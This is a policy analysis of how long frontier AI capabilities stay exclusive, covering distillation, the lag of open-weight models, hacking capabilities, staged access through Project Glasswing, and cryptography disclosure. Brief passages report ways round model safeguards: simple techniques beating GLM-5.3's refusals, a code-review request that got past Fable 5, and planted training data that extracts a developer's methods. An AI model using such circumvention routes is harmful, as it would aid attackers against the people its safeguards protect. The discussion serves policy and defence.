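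Rivals can also distill a model without its original reasoning, though less effectively. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trained a separate model to write a plausible line of reasoning for any given answer, and applied it to answers from GPT-5.6-Luna, a closed model that doesn't show its reasoning. A student model trained on the answers and the invented reasoning scored 8.93 percentage points higher on a test of school mathematics than one trained on the answers alone, and 6.40 points higher on a harder test. In *CoT-Proxy* (2026), student models learned to carry out long tasks from closed models' visible outputs and the summaries that any customer can get.

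### Making the answers less instructive

Another defence changes the answers for everyone, so that a student model learns less from them. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a contest between the developer and the student. The developer wants to stay close to its model's normal answers, while the student can choose which answers to concentrate on. If v is an answer's value for training, the developer's best defence is to multiply the probability of each answer by e^(−λv), which makes instructive answers rarer. The student's best response is to multiply the weight it gives each answer by e^(ηv), which makes instructive answers count for more. λ depends on how far the developer is willing to distort its model, and η on how selective the student is.

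The two factors have the same form, so in theory a student that rates answers the same way as the developer and selects just as strongly (η = λ) cancels the defence completely. In practice, the defence would still force the student to collect more answers to find enough good ones.

Allouah and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems. Researchers had usually tested defences against students that gave every answer equal weight. Against the best existing defences, selective students were about 50% more accurate than those students. One leading defence also made the teacher take about 2.9 times as long to produce its answers, compared with about 1.6 times for a defence that Allouah and colleagues designed. They give an example of an answer that a student would learn to ignore, in which the text breaks down into the word "raiding" over and over, making it useless to a paying customer too.

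### May a rival learn from what it can observe?

The law currently offers developers limited help. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, reports that US export controls don't cover large-scale unauthorised distillation. Developers' terms of service often forbid it, but a contract is hard to enforce against a foreign company that signed up under false names. Amodei wants new measures aimed at industrial-scale campaigns.

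Zuckerberg opposes such restrictions. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, August 2026) reports that he defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe." He added that the United States won't be able to lead if it restricts itself this way. Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it would probably gain from the freedom to learn from their models. But his principle also describes how most industries work. Car makers buy and take apart their competitors' cars, and AI developers trained their models on text that other people wrote.

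Fortune (2026) raised this last point against Anthropic, which had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over books. The judge had found it lawful to train on books but not to keep pirated copies of them. Similarly, Zuckerberg's principle is a good defence of a company that studies answers it obtained honestly, but it doesn't justify using stolen credit cards, or saving customers' private conversations and selling them.

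A law against fraud of this kind would have little effect on honest customers, but rivals could still use answers they obtained legitimately. A law against training on another model's answers would be much broader. It could also restrict university researchers who distil closed models to find out how much their answers reveal, and small companies that want a cheap model for one narrow task. Neither law would have much effect on companies in China unless breaking it could lose them something they need, such as access to American chips or customers.

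### Selling a capability or concealing it

Allouah and colleagues point out that the qualities that make a model's answers useful to customers, such as clear explanation, also make them useful for training a student model. No defence can completely separate customers from rivals who want to copy the model, because a rival can always pose as a customer or buy a customer's records.

Developers can still influence which model a rival copies. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to distil Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Z.ai could still learn from those two. If several companies sell models with similar abilities, how easy those abilities are to copy depends largely on the company with the weakest defences.

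The surest defence is not to sell the model to the public. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, which it gives only to selected users. It may have missed some, but a few known customers are much easier to watch than millions of strangers. However, the developer gives up revenue that could pay for its next model, and honest customers who aren't selected can't use this one.

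A developer can limit copying by selling a weaker model and keeping the best one for its own research. It can also sell the results of a capability instead of access to it. For instance, it could search a customer's software for flaws and hand over only the repairs, from which a rival would learn much less than from thousands of complete exchanges with the model. But most customers want a model they can question freely, and rivals can start copying such a model the day it is released.

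## How long does a capability stay exclusive if nothing is stolen?

Rivals will catch up even if a developer stops every theft and keeps its best model off the market so that they can't copy its answers. They can hire people who know the methods, read published research and wait for training to get cheaper. They also know that the capability is possible, so they can pay for experiments that would otherwise look too risky. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models between four and eight months behind the best closed ones.

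### Methods that leave with the staff

Developers can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but they can't do this with algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want developers to keep insights in fewer places, but think complete isolation may be infeasible.

They list 44 ways to obtain an insight without permission. Most also work against weights, but six are specific to insights: questioning former employees, getting current employees to reveal information in conversation, watching or listening from outside the building, watching or listening from inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and planting training data that makes a model reveal its developer's methods.

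Twenty experts helped to judge which methods would work for attackers at five levels of skill. The weakest attacker is roughly one person with limited professional experience, a few days and $1,000. The experts thought even this attacker could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, tampered software packages, gullible staff and former employees, because these routes depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. They ranked spying through people as the most serious threat. Their ratings are judgments about what could work and don't measure how often insights actually leak.

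Ideas often move between companies legally. An engineer who joins a competitor isn't allowed to take documents, but will remember which approaches failed. California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most agreements that would stop employees from joining a rival.

### Dividing a secret

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, dividing a secret so that few people know all of it. They define five security levels for insights, parallel to those for weights. At the second level, teams informally limit sensitive work to people who need it. The third adds formal compartments, each with its own access list and confidentiality agreement. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, so a spy who gets hired should see only one of them. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

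If 200 researchers all know a secret, any of 19,900 pairs might be overheard discussing it. If the developer divides the secret equally among ten groups of 20, only 1,900 pairs can discuss any part of it, and no one can take more than a tenth of it to a competitor. But dividing the secret also prevents 90% of the conversations in which one researcher might have solved another's problem.

The top two levels would change researchers' lives as well as their work. At the fourth level, a company restricts foreign travel, reviews what employees publish or post online, and requires them to report certain relationships. It also bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. The fifth level rules out remote work on the protected insights and includes living quarters on site. The experts mostly agreed that defending against leading states would require such measures and that the measures would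 be a heavy burden, but they disagreed about whether protecting the insights justified that burden.

Some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, while the isolated buildings required at the fifth security level can take years to build and approve. Such a building makes sense only for a company that expects to keep producing valuable secrets. The researchers suggest that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second.

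Even the strictest compartmentalization can't hide what a product reveals. Outsiders may never notice a subtle training trick, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an example of an idea that is easy to spot and reverse-engineer.

### From o1 to R1

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. This training made it much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI hid most of the model's reasoning from customers. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model with open weights, and a paper describing its method. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an analysis that found R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

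DeepSeek learned from the launch of o1 that long reasoning was worth pursuing. The general method, reinforcement learning, had been public for decades, and DeepSeek applied it by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer could check. It started from a strong model, DeepSeek-V3. The company put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, which excluded all earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Few organisations could have followed OpenAI so quickly, even if they knew the method.

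R1 may not have been an independent rediscovery, since the US agencies allege that DeepSeek was distilling American models from about the time o1 appeared. DeepSeek then published R1's method, making it available to every other developer, including those with no access to o1's hidden reasoning.

OpenAI announced o3, a stronger reasoning model, in December 2024, a month before R1 came out. It therefore kept its lead even though its earlier capability had stayed exclusive for only four months.

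### Training gets cheaper

A follower also benefits from improvements across the whole field. The estimate that the computing power needed for a given result halves about every eight months comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others. If a result takes computing power C today, then after t months it takes:

> C × (1/2)^(t/8)

The computing power needed for the same result halves three times in two years, to an eighth of what it was. If each halving took twelve months instead of eight, it would fall to a quarter.

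The data behind this estimate end in 2023, and RAND was still relying on the estimate in July 2026. Epoch AI's figures for individual models allow a rough check on later years. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, took about 16% as many, almost exactly what the eight-month trend predicts. DeepSeek-V3 also scored higher, so matching GPT-4 by then would probably have taken even fewer calculations.

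By contrast, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 in January 2026 with about an 86th of the computing power. Grok 4 was less than seven months old, and the trend would have predicted that matching it took a little more than half its computing power. Grok 4 was probably an inefficient model, because a month after it came out, GPT-5 beat it with about an eighth of the computing power. But Kimi K2.5 also came close to GPT-5, with less than a tenth of GPT-5's computing power.

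Epoch AI labels its computing estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, and a few pairs of models can't replace a study of the trend. Still, a difference this large is hard to explain by general progress alone. Either followers learn a lot from the particular models they are chasing, or their test scores overstate their abilities.

### Measuring the gap

Several groups estimate the gap between closed and open-weight models by measuring how old a closed model was when an open-weight model matched it. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), runs its own tests in five fields. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version of Epoch AI's score specialised for hacking skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published two estimates: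 *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026 and a comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 in December.

| Source and date | Skills tested | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best available each day | Varies | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
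| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on long ones | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months |

It isn't clear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's average was three months from 2023 to October 2025 and rose to four months in early 2026. AISI's estimate for hacking was between six and ten months through most of 2025, then fell to between four and seven months and has stayed at about that level since.

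The answer depends partly on what counts as a match. Epoch AI recalculated its scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results to see how much they varied by chance. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule is generous, since a model that is probably worse can still count as equal. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average gap grew from four months to six.

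The choice of tests matters even more. CAISI uses a method that psychologists developed for school exams, in which every model i has an ability θᵢ and every task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

> 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and one whose ability is one unit higher solves it 73% of the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, weighting its five fields equally.

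DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek chose, but eight months behind on those chosen by CAISI, a US government agency. It scored 90% on a public set of science questions, close to the 96% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of translating programs between programming languages, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. The US government wants American companies to lead, but CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly.

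This pattern suggests that public benchmarks make the gap look too short. Developers of open-weight models seem to tune more heavily for well-known tests, according to Epoch AI. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are also more robust than open-weight models with similar scores, especially when users keep giving them new kinds of problems.

The best closed models may also be missing from the comparison, because their developers haven't released them. OpenAI announced o3 almost four months before anyone could buy access to it. Counting from the date of sale would leave out those months, and any time OpenAI had the model before announcing it.

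Other problems make the gap look longer than it is. AISI didn't adjust its setup to get the best out of open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that outside evaluations by Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding software flaws. But CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Both findings could be right if the skills that Graphistry and Semgrep tested are easier to match than the ability to carry out a whole attack.

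A closed model's lead in capability can also differ from its lead in usefulness to a criminal. Government testers often measure closed models with the safeguards switched off, but a criminal who buys access gets the model with its safeguards on. An open-weight model that is six months behind and never refuses may already be more useful to a criminal than the newest closed model.

### A hacking capability spreads

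When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it called the model the first that could build sophisticated attack programs from start to finish by itself. By September, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that could also do this, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper comes from Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. In its simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

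GLM-5.3 may not have been as good as Mythos Preview, but it was good enough to be dangerous. Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag would make it roughly equal to the best closed models of about March, shortly before Anthropic's announcement. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, and the victim had to click only once.

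In AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, an attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June, reached step 11 on average. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 a month later and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two completed it in six and seven of ten attempts.

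From this single success, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that completing the attack was no longer exclusive to a small set of models. Completing it reliably was still exclusive, as were some harder skills. For example, when given known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome, the leading models took full control in about 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did.

In July AISI warned that it couldn't use its estimate of the gap to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By November the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were public, and it performed about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks to which AISI had added stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest network.

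A capability can lose its exclusivity gradually. First one open-weight model succeeds occasionally, then a better one succeeds often, and later models succeed at little expense. A defender who waits until open-weight models are as reliable as closed ones will be too late, because an attacker who can repeat an attack needs only occasional success.

### A lasting lead over capabilities that spread

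Suppose open-weight models always stay six months behind the leading developer's. If that developer kept improving its models for ten years, it would stay ahead the whole time, but each new capability would be available to everyone after six months.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, separates the two measurements. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of general ability, equal to a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The first comparison shows how quickly a given level of ability spread, and the second shows how far ahead the leader was.

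A gap that stays the same in months can still grow in capability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the computing power used for leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Better methods also made each unit of computing power about three times as effective each year, so effective computing power grew around fifteenfold a year. At that pace, a six-month lead is nearly a fourfold difference in effective computing power. If progress became twice as fast, the same lead would be a fifteenfold difference.

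Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says the lead has been about six months for several years and expects it to continue. It argues that people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it, because that takes far more computing power than they have. This is mostly right about building a successor, but people can still add new abilities through fine-tuning or better software around the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams and even individuals can afford these methods.

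The measurement that matters depends on the danger. If a bank's defenders have better models than the criminals attacking it, a lasting lead helps the bank. A lead helps much less against a model that can help someone make an engineered virus, because the virus would be just as deadly even if a much better model existed elsewhere.

### What limits on chips can lengthen

A simplified calculation shows how a shortage of chips would affect each kind of advantage. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power, and the leader's computing power grows fivefold a year. Both know the same methods, and improvements in those methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months. Ability depends only on computing power and methods.

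| Growth of the follower's computing power | Time until it matches the leader's current model | What happens to the gap after that |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year, like the leader's | 10 months | Stays at 10 months |
| Twofold a year | 16 months | Grows by about 4 months a year |
| None | 27 months | Grows by about 7 months a year |

In this example, the leader's current capability stays exclusive for only 27 months even if the follower's computing power is completely frozen, but the leader's lead keeps growing for as long as the freeze lasts. Chip limits are therefore better at preserving a country's or company's lead than at preventing a particular capability from spreading.

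The measured gaps are shorter than those in the table, even though Kimi K2.5 was trained with less than a tenth of the computing power used for GPT-5. So the follower in the example lacks some advantages that real followers have, such as distillation or better methods of their own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek as a case where better methods partly made up for a lack of hardware. Chip limits and secrecy about methods therefore support each other. A company short of chips can run fewer experiments and so discovers less by itself, but a well-informed new employee can tell it which experiments to skip.

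Limits on chips have much less effect once the weights are public, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. AISI found that, at advertised prices in July 2026, an attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the cheapest model also made less progress. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. An attacker who wants to run thousands of copies at once still needs many chips, so a shortage may limit the size of attacks more than the number of people who can attempt one.

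## What can defenders do with the time secrecy buys?

A developer that can keep a capability exclusive for only about six months may still do some good by holding it back, if defenders use those months to prepare. People who take this view reject both Zuckerberg's conclusion that secrecy isn't worth much and the hope of locking dangerous capabilities away for good. For them, secrecy has worked if the secret lasts longer than the preparation takes:

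> L > P

L is the time from when defenders start work until attackers get the capability, whether by theft, copying or their own research. P is the time defenders need to finish. Because L is measured from the start of that work, secrecy doesn't help if defenders never begin, however long the secret lasts.

The Defense Science Board's guess implies a 20% yearly risk of losing a secret. At that rate, a secret has a 95% chance of outlasting a three-month job, but only a 33% chance of outlasting a five-year one.

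Some preparation also helps before it is complete. If 70% of hospitals have fixed a software flaw by the time attackers get a new tool that exploits it, those hospitals are protected against attacks on that flaw. Other preparation, such as developing a vaccine, protects nobody until it is finished.

### Patches, ciphers and vaccines

| What defenders have to do | How long it takes | What six months of secrecy allows |
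|---|---|---|
| Repair a software flaw | Days or weeks to write the fix, then up to months for users to install it | Usually enough for one flaw, but not for thousands at once |
| Replace a cryptographic method everywhere | Years | Enough to protect the most important systems of a well-prepared organisation |
| Prepare for a new pathogen | Months for masks, years for most other defences | Enough to buy supplies and start research |

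Software companies already work to a timetable of this kind. By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps it secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a fix comes out if that is sooner. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. If that average leaves out flaws that had not yet been fixed, the true average will be longer.

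Changing a cryptographic method takes much longer, because the programs and devices at both ends of a connection have to support the new one. Systems are now moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. The US standards agency NIST published the first standards in 2024, and governments have set deadlines for the switch as late as 2035, according to *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026).

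Switching to new encryption can't protect messages that an enemy has already recorded. If an organisation needs one year to switch and its medical records must stay private for another 20, an attack that breaks the old encryption has to stay secret for 21 years. Forged signatures are less of a problem, because people can stop accepting the old type of signature once they have switched.

Pathogens are the hardest case. The first Covid-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, but the first approval in Britain still came about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. Many poorer countries then waited much longer for enough doses. A six-month lead over open-weight models would be too short even to get a vaccine approved at that speed, so defenders would have to start work before anyone had built the dangerous model.

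### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, made the best-known version of this argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was responding to people who want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and adding safeguards. She agreed that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them. But she thought indefinite restriction would fail and would threaten people's freedom.

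Toner's reason is that the cost of building the best model keeps rising while the cost of matching any fixed ability keeps falling. A government that wants to know who leads in AI can watch the few largest computing centres. But to stop anyone from getting AI help with a smallpox virus, it has to control an ability that gets cheaper every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but they would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

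Opponents of restriction often stop there, and Toner objects that this does nothing to reduce the danger. She proposes treating the gap between the newest models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made a related argument a year earlier, calling adaptation a crucial complement to restrictions on AI itself.

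The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a capability and ends when that capability is widely available. Developers can lengthen it by keeping new models private for a while, which Toner supports. Researchers can also make it start earlier by improving their forecasts, for example by testing how much a model helps beginners with laboratory work. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help beginners make known pathogens.

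For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and developing drugs and vaccines that work against many pathogens. For hacking, she suggests training critical infrastructure operators, building defensive tools with the newest models, and planning how to recover from a major attack. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these as sketches.

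An earlier forecast would be an easier way to gain time than secrecy, if people acted on it. In software, many organisations waited for a demonstration. Anthropic said in May 2026 that models already on general sale could find large numbers of flaws, and that the announcement of Mythos Preview had prompted many organisations to use them. Those organisations could have started earlier, without access to anything secret.

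Toner doesn't promise that her strategy will work. Defenders may run out of time if several dangers arrive within a few years, or if somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that society could adapt in the same way to AI systems that escape human control.

### Project Glasswing

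Anthropic tried the idea on a large scale with Project Glasswing, launched on 7 April 2026. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public but gave about 50 partners access so that they could repair their software before others had a similar model. This is called staged access. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among the partners. Because so many people depend on these organisations' software, one repair can protect millions who have no access to the model.

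By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Anthropic later counted at least 129,000 confirmed flaws of all kinds between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners and doesn't show how many of the flaws were fixed.

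Outsiders can't see most of the partners' repairs. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's public figures don't include whatever Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixes in its own products. The work seems to have gone quickly where companies could repair their own code. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many fixes as usual into one release. Customers of another Anthropic product used a publicly available model to fix over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks.

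Progress has been much slower on open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws it reports to these projects, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the figures for May.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
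| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
| No known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that rate of repair, the existing backlog would take nearly four years to clear. This estimate is too pessimistic in some respects, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and some reports are wrong. Anthropic sent almost two thirds of its reports without independent checks. But several maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

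The security company VulnCheck was harsher. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 37,966 findings. That comparison is unfair because most of those findings were still waiting for a human to check them, and maintainers couldn't fix flaws they hadn't heard about. The fairer figure is 629 out of 5,087, or about one in eight, which is still low.

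Garrity also found that attackers were known to have used only two of the 442 registered flaws credited to Anthropic. This could be because the flaws were not very useful to attackers or because maintainers fixed them in time, but we can't tell which from the count.

The unreported findings now have to be kept secret too. By November, Anthropic held nearly 33,000 possible flaws that it hadn't yet reported to the people who could fix them. An intelligence service that stole the list would get many leads without having to run the model. Anthropic has to guard the list for longer if human checking is slow.

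Nobody seems to have published how quickly the fixes reached users. Anthropic warns that a released fix may not be widely installed. A cloud company can update its own servers in a day, but a hospital may have to wait for a scanner's manufacturer to test the fix, and then wait until it can switch the scanner off.

### Who had to wait

The first partners included few organisations in power, water or healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners on 2 June, eight weeks after the launch. Many were from these sectors, and the new group covered more than 15 countries. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The two groups together made up at most about one in a thousand of them.

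A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. The public version didn't include the hacking ability. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it passed questions on cybersecurity and biology to an older model. Selected users got the same model with fewer safeguards, called Mythos 5.

On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company believed officials had heard of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. It adds that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. The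 government lifted the restrictions after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and let organisations it had approved regain access first.

The episode illustrates a difficulty for every scheme of staged access. A request to find and fix a flaw looks the same whether it comes from the code's owner or an attacker, so the AI developer has to judge the person as well as the request. In October Anthropic opened applications for three levels of vetted access. In one test, safeguards blocked all 50 hacking tasks for ordinary users, 46 for users with the basic defensive level and none for users authorised to stage mock attacks. The model completed 34 of the tasks for that last group.

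### Did defenders win the race?

The defenders' advantage ended at different times depending on which users and abilities are counted. GPT-5.5, which made a similar jump in April, was on public sale by June with its own safeguards. Open-weight models arrived later, GLM-5.3 by September, about five months after Glasswing launched, and Kimi K3.1 Pro by November. Both were slightly earlier than Anthropic had expected in June, when it predicted that many other companies would have such models within six to 12 months.

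Five months was enough for large companies to repair many of the flaws in code they controlled, but most of the open-source flaws needed longer, and organisations that rarely update their equipment needed longer still. In October, Anthropic conceded in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026) that it had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", and offered free scans to open-source projects and on-site engineers to infrastructure operators.

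Keeping the secret longer would have helped these defenders only a little. At the rate maintainers were working, six more months would have produced about 600 more open-source fixes and left thousands of reports unresolved. Donors or governments might achieve as much without secrecy by doubling the number of people who write and review fixes.

Other developers have adopted the approach. OpenAI said in September that it would put its Astra model on general sale but give trusted testers its strongest hacking abilities first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Days earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies had warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

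### The December cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models "in recent months" (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update that keeps the same method can't remove them. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

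They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also brought forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. On 2 December, three days before the statement, the National Security Agency had publicly called for a faster switch.

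Anthropic had acted differently in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and on a shortened version of AES, the most common cipher for bulk data. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them helped cryptographers without endangering anyone. The December weaknesses were in methods that people still rely on and will need time to replace.

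The companies said they found the weaknesses separately, but they did not say whether they found the same ones. Either answer suggests that others could follow. If the weaknesses are the same, each company's discovery stayed exclusive for months at most, whereas the secret British method stayed exclusive for about four years before RSA's inventors rediscovered it. If they are different, AI models have found more than one serious weakness in a short time, and there may be more to find. However, the two companies have very similar staff, methods and computing power, so a rival with much weaker models might take considerably longer.

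If open-weight models stay four to eight months behind, a comparable model could appear during 2027. The two companies may then finish their own switch just in time, but an organisation that plans to switch by 2035 could be years late. This comparison is rough because nobody outside knows how hard the weaknesses are to find or how much computing power an attack would take.

In July, months before the statement, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking ciphers, because the world was already replacing its old public-key methods. The replacement standards are finished, so P is only the time defenders need to install them.

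### Goldwasser on disclosure and discovery

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, responded to the government's warning on 4 December, the day before the joint statement. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she supports responsible disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, especially if people need time to assess it and respond. But she distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing the research that leads to it.

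Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it and failed. If that testing stops, a method may look safe only because no friendly researcher has tried the new tools on it. Goldwasser, whom Anthropic and OpenAI cited in their statement, adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies.

She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products and would benefit from more spending on cryptography. Her argument doesn't rely on that interest, but it depends on how far behind the adversaries are. If a hostile state would find the weakness within a year anyway, early research gives defenders a warning they wouldn't otherwise have. But if the state would have needed 20 years, the research creates a secret that its spies can steal much sooner. The two companies' separate discoveries make the shorter timeline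 more likely.

Caution about publishing also has drawbacks. Independent cryptographers can't check the assurance that the public is in no immediate danger. An organisation with a thousand old systems can't tell which to replace first, while the companies that know the details can start with their own most exposed systems.

### Objections to staged access

A software update can reveal the flaw it fixes, because attackers can compare the program before and after. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that a Mythos-class model needed 31 minutes to write an attack for a Windows flaw that was already public. Users therefore need to install each fix before attackers can use it to work out an attack. People whose devices update automatically will usually do so in time, but a water company that updates its pumps twice a year may be in more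 danger than before the fix came out. Such organisations gain more from measures that work against many flaws at once, such as two-step login and keeping equipment off the internet.

Staged access also favours whoever the developer selects. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and their competitors without access had to use weaker models. A bank outside the programme faced the same criminals as JPMorgan Chase but lacked its access to the model. Anthropic can reasonably answer that it chose partners whose software many others rely on, and that giving everyone access at once would have included the attackers. That is a good reason to start with the makers of operating systems and browsers, but a weaker one for choosing between competitors. A private company is also awkwardly placed to make that choice for the whole world.

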